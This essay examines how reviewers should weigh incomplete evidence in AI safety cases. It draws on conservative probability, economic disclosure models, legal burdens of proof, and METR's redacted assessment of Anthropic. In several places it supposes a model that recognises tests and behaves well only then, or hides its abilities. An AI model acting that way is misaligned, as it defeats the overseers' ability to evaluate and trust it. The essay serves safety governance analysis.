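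- The evidence consistently points one way, and someone has actively looked for evidence against it.
- Its interpretation is uncontroversial.
- It comes from a trusted source with no conflict of interest, or such a source has verified it.
- The methods are recognised, or independent experts have approved them.

A claim with strong knowledge behind it counts as true or false, and any other claim counts as uncertain. Hafver and colleagues illustrate this with software that finds cracks in photographs. Tests showed that it found as many cracks as human experts looking at the same pictures. But nobody had ruled out that experts might find more cracks by inspecting a structure in person. The claim that the software was as good as a physical inspection therefore remained uncertain, however strong the test results were.

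Hafver and colleagues argue that nobody should accept a case with any uncertainty left in it, which makes this an all-or-nothing standard. The one exception is that a reviewer can treat an uncertain claim as an assumption if someone can enforce it, or can detect when it stops being true and respond. An AI developer could use this exception for the claim that only vetted customers have access to a model, since it controls the accounts, but not for the claim that a model doesn't recognise tests. The developer's own test results would also fail the third condition until an independent evaluator verified them. Hafver and colleagues have not yet tried the method on real cases.

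### Assuming the worst

In a 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini defend probability against such objections, arguing that it provides a single way to handle many sources of doubt. They also count it as a benefit when the calculation shows, before a system goes into use, that there is little reason for confidence.

Researchers can show how little is known by giving a range, as Murray and colleagues did for the damage from ransomware. Ranges need calibrating too, since 90% ranges should contain the true value nine times out of ten.

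A reviewer can avoid guessing by assuming the worst about everything the expert has not said. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, develop conservative claims from an expert's partial confidence. Suppose an expert is 99% confident that a safeguard fails no more than once in 10,000 uses. In the worst case, the remaining 1% of doubt means that it always fails:

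0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.0101

The reviewer should therefore plan for a failure rate of about 1%, which is 100 times the expert's figure.

Conservative Bayesian inference adds test results to this reasoning. The expert states only what they actually believe, and the calculation uses the complete set of starting beliefs that gives the worst result while still fitting that statement. If the expert is 90% confident that the safeguard fails no more than once in 10,000 uses, the worst-case chance that it fails on the next use is about 10% before any tests. After 1,000 trials without a failure, that chance falls to about 1.4 in 10,000, because a safeguard that failed often would almost certainly have failed by then. Even an expert who started with only 50% confidence would reach about 3.8 in 10,000.

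These figures are much better than testing or expert opinion could provide alone, and the expert doesn't have to invent any beliefs to get them. But the trials must represent real use. If the expert's 10% doubt is that the model behaves well only in tests, 1,000 clean trials don't reduce it, and the worst case stays at 10% or slightly more.

### Where a number is worth having

Developers can now calibrate claims about how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use by predicting the rate and comparing it with what they observe after release. They can also support an upper limit of around 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000 on the rate of a specific failure, if they can run enough trials and have good evidence that the model behaves the same way outside the tests. It is harder to put a number on a claim that a model lacks some ability. Supporting that claim requires tasks that the model still fails, and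 a positive control to show that the evaluators' methods would have revealed the ability if the model had it.

Nobody can yet calibrate a figure for the chance that a model will cause a catastrophe, that it is hiding its abilities, or that it will enable a kind of attack no one has thought of. The rarest harms are too rare for testing to measure. Kaur calculates that for harm rates below about 1 in 70,000, even a clean result from 100,000 trials would not double the odds that a model has half the given rate rather than the full rate. Kaur recommends that developers facing such harms state that clean tests cannot certify the model, and identify the other evidence they are relying on.

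A probability can help a reviewer compare doubts about AI safety claims, but it isn't precise enough to serve as a cut-off by itself. For catastrophic harms, a graded standard therefore needs either a very large margin or some fixed requirements that don't depend on the probability.

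## What should a reviewer infer from a gap in the evidence?

A missing test result can mean that nobody ran the test, or that the developer ran it and left out the result because it was unfavorable. The reviewer's inference should depend on how likely each explanation is.

In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) objected that the company had counted one missing survey answer as a negative answer. Someone who skips a question might hold any view, so the blank was almost no evidence either way. But one of METR's own reasons for thinking that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research in key fields was that nobody had publicly reported the model doing so. That inference is sounder, because Anthropic had released the model and somebody would probably have noticed if it could.

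### Why sellers reveal what they know

Economists have studied silence in markets where sellers know more about a product than buyers do. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagines someone selling apples in closed boxes. Buyers can see that a box holds up to 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted them. The seller can be vague but cannot lie, since buyers can count the apples later. If the seller promises "at least six" on the label, buyers should assume exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. They should assume that an unlabeled box is empty.

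Suppose that every AI developer has tested its model, and that the models' safety quality is spread evenly between 0 (worst) and 1 (best). If a reviewer gives silent developers the average score of 0.5, those with better results will publish them. The average among the rest is then 0.25, so once the reviewer adjusts the score, developers above 0.25 gain by publishing too. This continues until every developer except the worst has a reason to publish. Economists call this unravelling, and Paul Milgrom described it in the same year as Grossman. A reviewer can bring it about without the power to demand documents, by assuming the worst that fits what each developer has disclosed. If a developer reports that its model solved "fewer than half" of a set of hacking challenges, the reviewer should assume it solved just under half.

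The argument requires that developers know how safe their models are, that reviewers know they know, that publishing costs nothing, and that reviewers can check what is published. Where buyers can't check quality directly, Grossman suggests that sellers offer a warranty against breakdown, and that buyers should be suspicious of anything less than full cover. This works for a car but works badly for a catastrophe, because no company can compensate people for more than it owns.

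### When a developer may have nothing to show

Many AI developers have not run the test that a reviewer wants to see, so a missing result doesn't necessarily mean they are hiding a bad one. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) uses this kind of uncertainty to explain why managers withhold some information. If investors can't tell whether a manager has a forecast, a manager with a bad forecast can withhold it and appear to have none.

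Suppose that half of 1,000 developers have no test result and cannot prove that they have none. Quality is again spread evenly from 0 to 1. The reviewer gives every silent developer the same score, t, which is the average quality of the silent group. A developer with a result above t publishes it, and one with a result below t stays silent. The silent group therefore contains the 500 developers without results, whose average quality is 0.5, and another 500t who are hiding results that average t/2. So:

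t = (500 × 0.5 + 500t × t/2) ÷ (500 + 500t)

This simplifies to t² + 2t − 1 = 0, which gives t = √2 − 1, or about 0.41. Of the 500 developers with results, 293 publish and 207 hide them. The silent group's average is also 0.41, so the reviewer's score is right on average, although 29% of the group is hiding results.

A reviewer who assumes the worst when a developer publishes no result gives that developer a score of 0. Every developer with a result above 0 then publishes it, so the reviewer sees even the low ones. But the 500 developers who have no results also score 0, although their average quality is 0.5.

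A reviewer who treats silence as neutral gives each silent developer a score of 0.5, the average for all developers. If 250 developers hide their results and the silent group's true average is 0.42, the reviewer overrates the group by only 0.08 on average, but overrates those 250 by an average of 0.25.

A reviewer who correctly estimates the average quality of the silent group can still make bad decisions. Suppose the reviewer approves any model with an expected quality of at least 0.4. The 200 developers whose results fall below that will stay silent, and the silent group's average will be 0.41. The reviewer will therefore approve the whole group, including 200 models whose developers know they are below the standard and 200 substandard models that nobody has tested. Refusing all silent developers would avoid this, but would also block 300 untested models that are good enough.

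Silence is stronger evidence of a poor result when more developers have results. If a share p of developers has none, those with results stay silent only when their result is below t = √p ÷ (1 + √p). This threshold is 0.24 when 10% of developers lack results and 0.09 when 1% do.

The same reasoning applies to the earlier example of a strong test, where an untested model had a 10% chance of being dangerous. If developers publish passes and hide failures, a missing result changes that figure as follows:

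| Chance that the developer ran the test | Chance that the model is dangerous, if the developer shows no result |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 50% | 17% |
| 90% | 42% |
| 100% | 68% |

A reviewer should therefore try to find out whether a result exists, even if the developer will not share it. Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* found that firms withhold less as investors become more likely to know whether a firm has received information. An AI developer could let reviewers know which results exist by announcing each test before running it, or by letting an outsider inspect its records of past tests.

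### What courts infer from lost evidence

Courts have a similar rule, the adverse inference, which lets a jury assume that evidence a party destroyed or withheld would have hurt that party. In US federal civil cases, Rule 37(e) has covered lost electronic evidence since December 2015. It allows an adverse inference only if the party had a duty to preserve the evidence, failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and intended to deprive the other side of it, and if the evidence cannot be replaced. A judge who finds all this can tell the jury to presume that the evidence was unfavourable, or even decide the case against the party. Several federal appeals courts had previously held that negligence could be enough, as *Rule 37(e)* (2015) explains. The new rule did not change the law on physical evidence.

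The lost material must also matter to the case. In 2021 a federal court in California approved an adverse inference against a man who was suing Orange County and had deleted his Facebook account. According to eDiscovery Law, the court found that he had a duty to keep the account, that he deleted it with a culpable state of mind, and that the account was relevant to his claims.

In *Hoffer v. Tellone*, a man who accused police officers in Yonkers, New York, of excessive force asked for an adverse inference because a video of him being tased was missing. The trial judge refused because there was no "clear evidence" that the video had ever existed and too little evidence that any officer had meant to deprive him of it. On appeal, the Second Circuit held that the inference requires intent, not just negligence, according to National Law Review's *Second Circuit*.

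The conditions make sense as rules of inference as well as rules of fairness. If the video never existed, its absence doesn't suggest that anyone hid something, just as a developer that ran no test has no result to hide. A careless person loses helpful and harmful evidence alike, so a careless loss reveals little about what the evidence contained. An AI reviewer can reason the same way about what a lost test result probably showed. But a reviewer who doesn't assume the worst still lacks the evidence. If a developer accidentally deletes its only test of attacks on power grids, the loss doesn't count against the developer, but it still has no support for the claim that its model can't help with such attacks.

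### Evidence that METR saw and readers did not

Developers may also keep favourable evidence secret because publishing it would help their competitors. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* pairs Dye's model with Robert Verrecchia's 1983 model, in which disclosure is costly. Suppose every developer has a result, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and publishing costs a developer as much as a 0.1 drop in quality. A developer at the threshold t gets t − 0.1 by publishing and t/2, the average quality of silent developers, by staying silent. These are equal when t is 0.2, so developers below 0.2 stay silent. Doubling the cost doubles the threshold. A reviewer who believes that secrecy protects something valuable should therefore hold silence against a developer less, which gives developers a reason to exaggerate the cost.

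In November 2026, Anthropic gave this reason for the redactions in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research and development. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that METR received internal data and interviewed staff over about 11 weeks. METR accepts donations but no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access to their models.

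Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that they would not have been surprised by a rate 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. METR also estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for most of the acceleration.

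METR was free to publish these conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them. By comparison, Anthropic had removed five passages from the public version of its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, which METR reviewed in March 2026. For the November assessment, METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

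Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. Three weeks earlier, its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) had made a broader case for secrecy. It argued that some safety information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive, so the company relies on evaluators to report on it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. According to Brinsa, METR objected that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

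An adverse inference would be a mistake here, because METR saw the redacted evidence and took it into account. A reader who marked Anthropic down for hiding it would count the same evidence twice. But readers can't check METR's reasoning, and METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The published benchmark analysis isn't enough to settle the matter. Brinsa reports that its main estimate was an acceleration of 1.9 times, but that other assumptions about task difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and most of them fitted the data about equally well. At 1.1 there would be hardly any acceleration to explain. Readers who accept the figure of about two are therefore trusting METR's reading of evidence they can't see.

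The redactions led to a dispute between Anthropic and a British House of Commons committee. On 4 December, White (2026), who heads Anthropic in Britain and Ireland, refused in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* to give the committee the full report. White accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify and called it "a trade-off". The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), replied the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. He recognised a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but said that this did not rule out a confidential copy, and asked for one by 11 December. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have accepted the redactions in order to get a report at all, but also wants Congress to subpoena the company.

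Byrne has the stronger argument. The risk of helping competitors is a reason not to publish the report, but a much weaker reason to withhold it from a few people who are bound to keep it secret. Every extra reader adds some risk of a leak, so Anthropic could still argue that the committee's need is too small to justify that risk, but White did not make that argument in the letter.

Technical methods can remove some of the need for secrecy. In August 2026, Google and the auditing organisation AVERI reported a pilot test of Google's Gemini model in which Google could not see the questions and AVERI could not see the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes that AVERI gave Google a confidential report and published no safety score, and that the method still requires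 some trust in Google. The method also suits a fixed set of questions much better than an inquiry like METR's, which depended on internal records and conversations with staff.

### Producing evidence before checking claims

Six weeks before the Anthropic assessment came out, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argued that outside reviewers were concentrating on the wrong job. Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, thinks it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" safety claims. AI companies' claims about losing control of their systems are too vague to confirm or refute, and no company makes public claims that cover all the important questions. Nobody has a settled way to measure whether an AI would try to undermine human control. Good results on alignment tests may only show that training taught the model to do well on those tests.

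Cotra therefore wants companies and outside investigators to produce far more concrete evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Competitors could then copy safety methods and test them on their own systems, which is hard to arrange privately. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain than company employees from moving fast, could help set standards. Publication would also expose weak or overly friendly evaluators, since readers could check how they reached their conclusions.

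On this view, a gap in a safety case is mainly a research question. If nobody knows whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, neither rejecting the case nor lowering the reviewer's confidence from 90% to 80% answers the question. But someone still has to decide whether to release the model in the meantime, and Cotra's argument gives no rule for that. Grossman's reasoning suggests a limit to prioritising producing evidence over verifying it. Silence counts against a developer only if its rivals' disclosures can be trusted, so someone has to check at least the basic facts, such as which model a company tested and whether it reported every run. Cotra accepts that outsiders will have to trust evaluators not to lie, but doesn't want them to have to trust evaluators' judgement on difficult scientific questions.

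Cotra admits that limited staff and the need to protect trade secrets make full transparency impossible. An earlier METR investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face described its methods but did not include its prompts or code. The Anthropic assessment fell much further short of Cotra's ideal.

### Does either standard reward not looking?

A common objection to strict standards is that a developer who will suffer for bad news may avoid looking for it. Lenient standards invite the opposite objection, that a developer who suffers little for missing evidence has no reason to gather it. The worked example can test both. Suppose a developer does not yet know the quality of its model, can test it for free and wants the highest possible score:

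| Score for silence | Can the developer hide a bad result? | Score without testing | Average score with testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (worst case) | Yes | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.41 (average of the silent group) | Yes | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| 0.5 (neutral) | Yes | 0.5 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 (neutral) | No | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The developer gains most from testing, 0.5 on average, when the reviewer treats silence most harshly. Scoring silence neutrally cuts that gain to about 0.13. If the developer must publish every result but loses nothing by having none, the gain disappears and even a cheap test is not worth running. The objection to lenience is therefore sound, and it is stronger when a lenient reviewer also requires full disclosure.

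The objection to strictness is sound for optional tests. Once a model has passed every required test on an all-or-nothing list, another test can't improve the outcome and might reverse it. A developer that suspects an unlisted danger then has a reason not to test for it.

Graded standards create the same problem for any model already above the cut-off. In the earlier example, passing the weak test lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to 3.4%, while failing it raises that chance to 61%. If the reviewer tolerates a 5% chance of danger, the reviewer would refuse the untested model, so the developer should run the test. If the reviewer tolerates 15%, the developer already has approval and running the test could only put it at risk. A graded standard therefore encourages testing only until there is enough confidence in the model's safety for approval. Letting an outside evaluator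 choose some of the tests would help under either standard, because the developer could no longer decide what to leave untested.

Penalties for hiding bad results may lead to less disclosure. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017) models a seller who must compensate buyers if caught withholding an estimate of an asset's value. In the model, the seller discloses less often when damages are higher or getting caught is more likely. The likely reason is that buyers who expect compensation will pay more for an asset that comes with no information. This effect may not carry over to AI safety, because a possible fine gives a reviewer no reason to think a silent developer's model is safer.

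*No news is good news* (Marinovic and Varas, 2016) found that the risk of being sued for hiding bad news leads firms to publish less good news, although stricter law may still be an efficient way to get information out. If developers expect to be caught hiding a failed test, their silence becomes more reassuring and they have less need to publish a pass. But this threat doesn't affect a developer that never ran the test, so a duty to disclose does little good without a duty to test.

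## What legal burdens of proof say about the cost of each kind of error

A duty to test doesn't specify how good the results have to be. Courts face a similar problem in every trial, because they have to reach a yes-or-no verdict from incomplete and conflicting evidence. They use two burdens to do this. A party meets the burden of production by offering enough evidence on a disputed point that a jury could find in its favour. It must then meet the burden of persuasion by convincing the jury to a set degree.

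### Losing before the jury decides

The burden of production works much like an all-or-nothing standard. A prosecutor or civil claimant has to prove every element of the crime or claim. If a prosecutor lacks sufficient evidence on any element, the judge should acquit without waiting for the jury, as the treatise chapter *§ 4.04 Burden of Production* explains. The US Supreme Court took a similar approach to civil cases in *Celotex v. Catrett* (1986), where it wrote that a complete failure of proof on one essential element "necessarily renders all other facts immaterial" (FindLaw's text). A cyber safety case with no evidence about novel attacks would fail in the same way.

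The Court added that the party must first have adequate time for discovery, when each side can demand documents and testimony from the other. A reviewer of AI safety cases who borrowed this rule would tell developers in advance which claims need evidence and give them time to gather it.

Even this burden is a matter of degree. How much evidence could convince a jury depends on how sure the jury has to be, so a party facing a stricter standard of persuasion also needs more evidence to get its case to the jury.

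### Why some cases need stronger proof

*Addington v. Texas* (1979) is a leading case on why the standard of proof varies. Frank Addington's mother had asked a Texas court to commit him indefinitely to a mental hospital. He accepted that he was mentally ill but disputed that he was dangerous. He argued that the state should have to prove its case beyond a reasonable doubt, as in a criminal trial. The Texas Supreme Court required only that the state's case be more likely true than not.

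The US Supreme Court disagreed with both. It explained that a standard of proof serves to "allocate the risk of error between the litigants" (judgment published by Justia). In an ordinary dispute about money, the two sides share that risk roughly equally. In a criminal trial, society takes on almost all of it and accepts that some guilty people will go free. The Court decided that someone facing indefinite confinement has much more to lose from a mistake than the state does, so it required the state to provide "clear and convincing" evidence.

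In Addington v. Texas, the US Supreme Court did not require proof beyond a reasonable doubt for civil commitment, partly because psychiatric diagnosis is so uncertain. Under that standard, the state might never be able to prove that a person was dangerous, and people in desperate need of care would go without it. The Court also reasoned that doctors, relatives and friends would have continuing opportunities to correct a mistaken commitment.

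For AI, these two reasons conflict. Nobody can yet prove beyond a reasonable doubt that a highly capable model is safe, which favours a more lenient standard. The difficulty of correcting mistakes favours a stricter one, because a company cannot recall a model once outsiders have copied it, and nobody can undo a catastrophe. The Supreme Court treated permanence as a reason to require stronger proof in *Santosky v. Kramer* (1982), a case about ending parents' legal rights to their children. The Native American Rights Fund's copy of the case summary describes such a decision as "final and irrevocable".

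Courts rarely put numbers on these standards, but legal probabilists, who analyse trials with probability theory, do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) gives typical figures. Each figure implies how much worse it is to find wrongly against a defendant than to find wrongly in the defendant's favour:

| Standard | Typical use | Probability required | Implied cost of a wrong finding against the defendant |
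|---|---|---|---|
| Balance of probabilities | Disputes about money | Over 50% | The same as the opposite mistake |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Commitment to a hospital | About 75–80% | 3 to 4 times as high |
| Beyond a reasonable doubt | Criminal trials | About 95% | 19 times as high |

In *Addington*, the Court found no direct studies of how standards of proof affect real juries, and it suspected that jurors struggle most with the middle standard.

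### A threshold for releasing a model

The same reasoning gives a rule for AI. Suppose that releasing a model brings a benefit B if it is safe and causes a loss L if it is dangerous, and that refusing it brings neither. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, releasing it is worth, on average:

(1 − p) × B − p × L

This is above zero only if:

p < B ÷ (B + L)

Put another way, the odds that the model is safe must be higher than L ÷ B. If the loss would be 50 times the benefit, the reviewer needs odds of more than 50 to 1, or just over 98% confidence.

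In the running example of the weak and strong tests, the reviewer's decision depends on how large the loss could be:

| Evidence | Probability of danger | L = 5B (limit 16.7%) | L = 50B (limit 2.0%) | L = 1,000B (limit 0.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 10% | Release | Refuse | Refuse |
| Pass on the weak test | 3.4% | Release | Refuse | Refuse |
| Pass on the strong test | 0.6% | Release | Release | Refuse |

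When the loss is 50 times the benefit, missing evidence disqualifies a model under a graded standard, just as it would under a rule requiring the strong test. But a reviewer using the graded standard can explain why the test is necessary, and would stop requiring it if the possible loss were smaller.

How strict a standard of evidence should be depends only on the ratio of loss to benefit. Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, makes the same point about criminal trials, where people often justify a strict standard by saying that the stakes are high. High stakes also make wrongful acquittals worse, and multiplying the harms from both kinds of error by the same number doesn't change their ratio. Someone who wants a strict standard for AI has to show that the possible losses are large compared with the benefits, not just that AI is important.

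The middle column also depends on how often a dangerous model passes the strong test, which the example assumes is 5% of the time. At L = 50B, the reviewer should approve the model if this rate is 17% or lower. If one dangerous model in five recognises the test and behaves well, as in an earlier example, the rate rises to 24% and the reviewer should refuse.

### What a binary finding leaves out

British family courts use a yes-or-no rule for past facts and a graded one for future harm. In *In re B (Children)* (2008), a trial judge could not decide whether alleged sexual abuse had happened. Lord Hoffmann described the rule for past facts as a "binary system", with nothing between 0 and 1. If the party with the burden fails to prove a fact, the court treats it as not having happened. Baroness Hale explained that a "real possibility" of abuse was not enough because an accused parent would then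 have to prove that it had not taken place. The court also refused to raise the standard of proof for more serious allegations.

The seriousness of the harm does matter for predictions. Under *In re S-B (Children)* (2009), a court can act on a smaller chance that a child will be killed than that a child will miss school, but it must base the prediction on proven facts. The trial judge had thought it 60% likely that the father had injured a baby and 40% likely that the mother had, and approved removing the baby's younger brother because the mother might have been responsible. According to the UK Supreme Court's press summary, *S-B (Children)* (2009), the justices found such percentages "positively unhelpful" and ordered a complete rehearing.

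An AI reviewer could copy this structure by settling past facts, such as whether a test was valid, before estimating future harm. But doubt about a past fact could then disappear from the estimate. Suppose a reviewer is 60% confident that the strong test was valid, and thinks that if it wasn't, dangerous models pass as often as safe ones. The civil standard would treat the test as valid, so a pass would leave a 0.6% chance of danger. If the reviewer keeps the 40% doubt in the calculation, the chance is 4.6%. At L = 50B, the first figure leads to release and the second to refusal. With the doubt included, the reviewer would need to be about 87% confident that the test was valid to approve the model.

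Making the developer prove that the test was valid wouldn't solve this, because a 60% probability that it was valid would still meet the civil standard. Family courts accept the lost information to protect parents from unproven suspicions. A reviewer deciding whether to expose the public to a catastrophe has much less reason to accept it.

Judging each element separately can also hide how weak a case is overall. Suppose a claimant must prove two independent facts and shows each to be 70% likely. Both meet the civil standard, but the chance that both are true is only 49%. The legal scholar Edward Cheng has suggested comparing this with each alternative separately. There is a 21% chance that only the first fact is true, a 21% chance that only the second is, and a 9% chance that neither is, so the claimant's story is the most probable of the four. The logician Rafal Urbaniak objects that the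 alternatives together could still be more probable than the claimant's story, as they are here, at 51%.

Urbaniak's objection is decisive for safety cases, because harm can follow if any necessary subclaim is false. With L = 50B, the required probability is 98%. Two independent subclaims at 98.5% each meet that standard, but the chance that both are true is only 97%, so the reviewer should refuse approval.

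### The gatecrasher paradox

A verdict can seem unjust even when it rests on a correct probability. In 1977 the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, only 499 of whom had paid. Nobody issued tickets, and no witness can say who paid. Any given spectator is 50.1% likely to be a gatecrasher, and so would lose a civil case if the standard is a probability above 50%. The organisers could sue every spectator and win each case, including those against the 499 who had paid.

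The problem remains at a higher threshold. In a similar puzzle by Charles Nesson, 99 of 100 prisoners in a yard attack and kill a guard, and nothing shows which one took no part. Each prisoner is 99% likely to be guilty, but few people would convict any of them on that evidence alone.

The 10% figure for an untested AI model is the same kind of evidence. It would apply to any new model, regardless of how carefully its developer had built it. When L is 5B, this figure alone is enough to permit release under the formula.

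Philosophers and lawyers disagree about what is wrong with the rodeo verdict. Some say that the organisers could have presented the same statistic against any spectator, whether or not that person had paid, so the statistic has a likelihood ratio of 1 and proves nothing. Christian Dahlman argues that, under plausible assumptions, the ratio is well above 1. Dahlman's own objection is that verdicts based on group statistics give nobody a reason to obey the law, because people who obey it do no better than people who break it.

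Part of the discomfort comes from blaming individuals for what a group did. That matters less in AI safety, since approving or refusing a model doesn't convict anyone. But the point about incentives applies directly. If reviewers approve every new model because most earlier ones were safe, a developer gains nothing by making its own model safer.

### How complete is the evidence?

Cohen's answer was to stop treating the strength of a case as a probability. The probabilities that a claim is true and that it is false must add up to 100%, so a low probability that a model is safe means a high probability that it is dangerous, even if the reviewer has almost no evidence either way. In a passage quoted by Harvard Wiki, Cohen instead pictures a trial as "a contest of case-strength or case-weight", in which both sides can have weak cases. A reviewer of an untested model could then report little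 evidence of either safety or danger, which a split of 90% to 10% would not show.

The usual reply is that likelihood ratios already show this. A rumour that a model is safe might have a ratio barely above 1, so it is weak evidence of safety but not strong evidence of danger. Cohen's approach is also hard to apply to release decisions because it only ranks cases by strength. A reviewer needs to know how much stronger the case must be when the loss is 50 times the benefit than when it is five times the benefit.

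The economist John Maynard Keynes had a related idea, the weight of evidence, which Dale Nance's *The Burdens of Proof* (2016) describes as the total amount of relevant evidence, whichever side it favours. The strong test therefore adds weight whether the model passes or fails.

Nance thinks courts should have all the evidence they would reasonably expect from a conscientious investigation. Other scholars would lower the probability of a claim when the evidence for it is incomplete. This disagreement resembles the one between combined and graded standards. As with adverse inferences, lowering the probability makes sense only if the gap suggests that someone is hiding a bad result. *The Burdens of Proof* also rejects the assumption that weight has to be part of an overall judgement of the evidence. A reviewer can ask how likely the model is to be dangerous and, separately, whether to gather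 more evidence before deciding.

The threshold formula leaves out that second question because it compares releasing a model now with never releasing it. Suppose the reviewer can also wait for a test. At L = 5B, releasing the untested model is worth 0.4B on average. Running the strong test first and releasing the model only if it passes is worth 0.83B:

0.9 × 0.95 × B − 0.1 × 0.05 × 5B = 0.83B

So the untested model meets the threshold, but the reviewer should still insist on the test unless it would cost more than 0.43B. The same calculation gives the value of other combinations, if the tests' errors are independent and the reviewer always makes the better choice after seeing the results:

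| Possible loss | Decide with no test | Run one strong test first | Run two strong tests first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5B | 0.40B | 0.83B | 0.85B |
| 50B | 0 | 0.61B | 0.80B |
| 1,000B | 0 | 0 | 0.56B |

At the highest stakes, one strong test is worth nothing, because the reviewer would refuse the model even if it passed, but two tests together are worth 0.56B. A reviewer who grades the evidence therefore has good reason to demand all the tests or none when the possible loss is very large. At the lowest stakes, the second test adds only 0.02B and may not be worth the delay.

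### When the standard changes what people do

These calculations all assume that 10% of models are dangerous whatever rule the reviewer applies. Kaplow, a professor of law and economics at Harvard, argues that people who discuss legal standards usually make the same mistake. They consider how likely it is that the person in court did something harmful, and ignore how the standard affects what people do before any case reaches court.

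If courts require less evidence to impose a penalty, they deter more harmful acts but also discourage harmless acts that might look suspicious, which Kaplow calls chilling. The best standard depends on how many people considering each kind of act are close to changing their minds, and on how much society gains or loses when they do. It can be far above or below 50%. Where the harm is extreme and easy to deter, and little useful activity is at risk, even quite weak evidence should be enough for a penalty.

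A stricter standard of proof could also lead courts to convict more innocent people in total, even though each innocent defendant has a better chance of acquittal. When the police investigate crimes after they happen, demanding stronger evidence may weaken deterrence and so lead to more crimes. More crimes lead to more investigations, which bring more innocent people under suspicion.

Kaplow treats licences and drug approvals separately because they regulate future conduct. In these cases the decision-maker can weigh harms and benefits much as in the threshold formula. For example, an examiner should be more certain before licensing someone to drive a truck full of hazardous chemicals than before licensing an ordinary driver. But many such decisions also influence what people do before they apply. A drug company chooses what to research partly based on what it expects regulators to approve.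 The best standard then has to account for both this influence and the harms and benefits of the approved conduct.

Decisions about AI are mixed in this way. Suppose reviewers approve untested models because the possible loss is only 5B, and developers respond by cutting their safety work. If the share of dangerous models rises from 10% to 20%, it exceeds the 16.7% limit, and releasing a model is then worth −0.2B on average. The developers' response to the rule has removed the justification for it.

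A developer's reward for making a model safe is the resulting increase in its chance of approval. Kaplow, in *Optimal Proof Burdens, Deterrence, and the Chilling of Desirable Behavior*, notes that in models concerned only with deterrence, the best standard maximises the difference between the chance of a penalty for harmful acts and the chance for benign ones. In the running example, a rule that requires the strong test approves 95% of safe models and 5% of dangerous ones, a difference of 90 percentage points. With the weak test, the difference is 65 points. If a rule approves everything or refuses everything, the difference is zero. Strict standards therefore encourage safety work only if a safe model has a realistic chance of meeting them.

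Kaplow admits that the numbers needed to set the best standard are hard to find. Nobody has measured how AI developers respond to different evidence standards, so these examples show what could happen but not how large the effects would be.

### Who should bear the burden for AI?

The burden of proof falls on different people in different fields. A state that wants to confine someone has to justify it, while a person who wants to drive has to pass a test. In Kaplow's analysis of licences, the starting presumption only breaks ties, because the tribunal weighs the same harms and benefits either way. The presumption matters far more when evidence is missing. When nobody produces any, an AI model goes on sale if the regulator has to prove it dangerous, but not if the developer has to prove it safe.

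Arguments for putting the burden of proof on developers often draw on the precautionary principle, which has weaker and stronger forms. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, says that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. This allows a government to act on incomplete evidence but does not assign the burden of proof. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists and campaigners issued in 1998, goes further and places it on whoever proposes the activity.

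*Safety cases for frontier AI*, Dalrymple and colleagues and the Statement on Superintelligence all take the stronger position. The best reason for it is that developers control most of the evidence but do not bear most of the loss. Suppose a catastrophe would cost society 50B, but the developer could lose at most 5B before going bankrupt. If the developer also collects the whole benefit, it would accept up to a 16.7% chance of danger, while society should accept only 2%. The developer would therefore release an untested model that society should refuse. A regulator who had to prove danger would need test results that the developer has little reason to produce.

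Critics reply that refusing a safe technology also does harm. Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong precautionary principle forbids every option, including regulation, because each carries some risk. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen calls the principle an enemy in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) and argues that slowing AI down will cause deaths that AI could have prevented.

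These lost benefits are B in the formula, and the critics are right that a reviewer has to count them. If the benefit is ten times what the reviewer assumed, the loss is five times the benefit instead of 50 times, and the limit rises from 2% to 16.7%, which the untested model meets. Greenblatt's point about less careful rivals also weakens the case for refusal, because holding back one model prevents less harm if another company soon releases an equally dangerous one.

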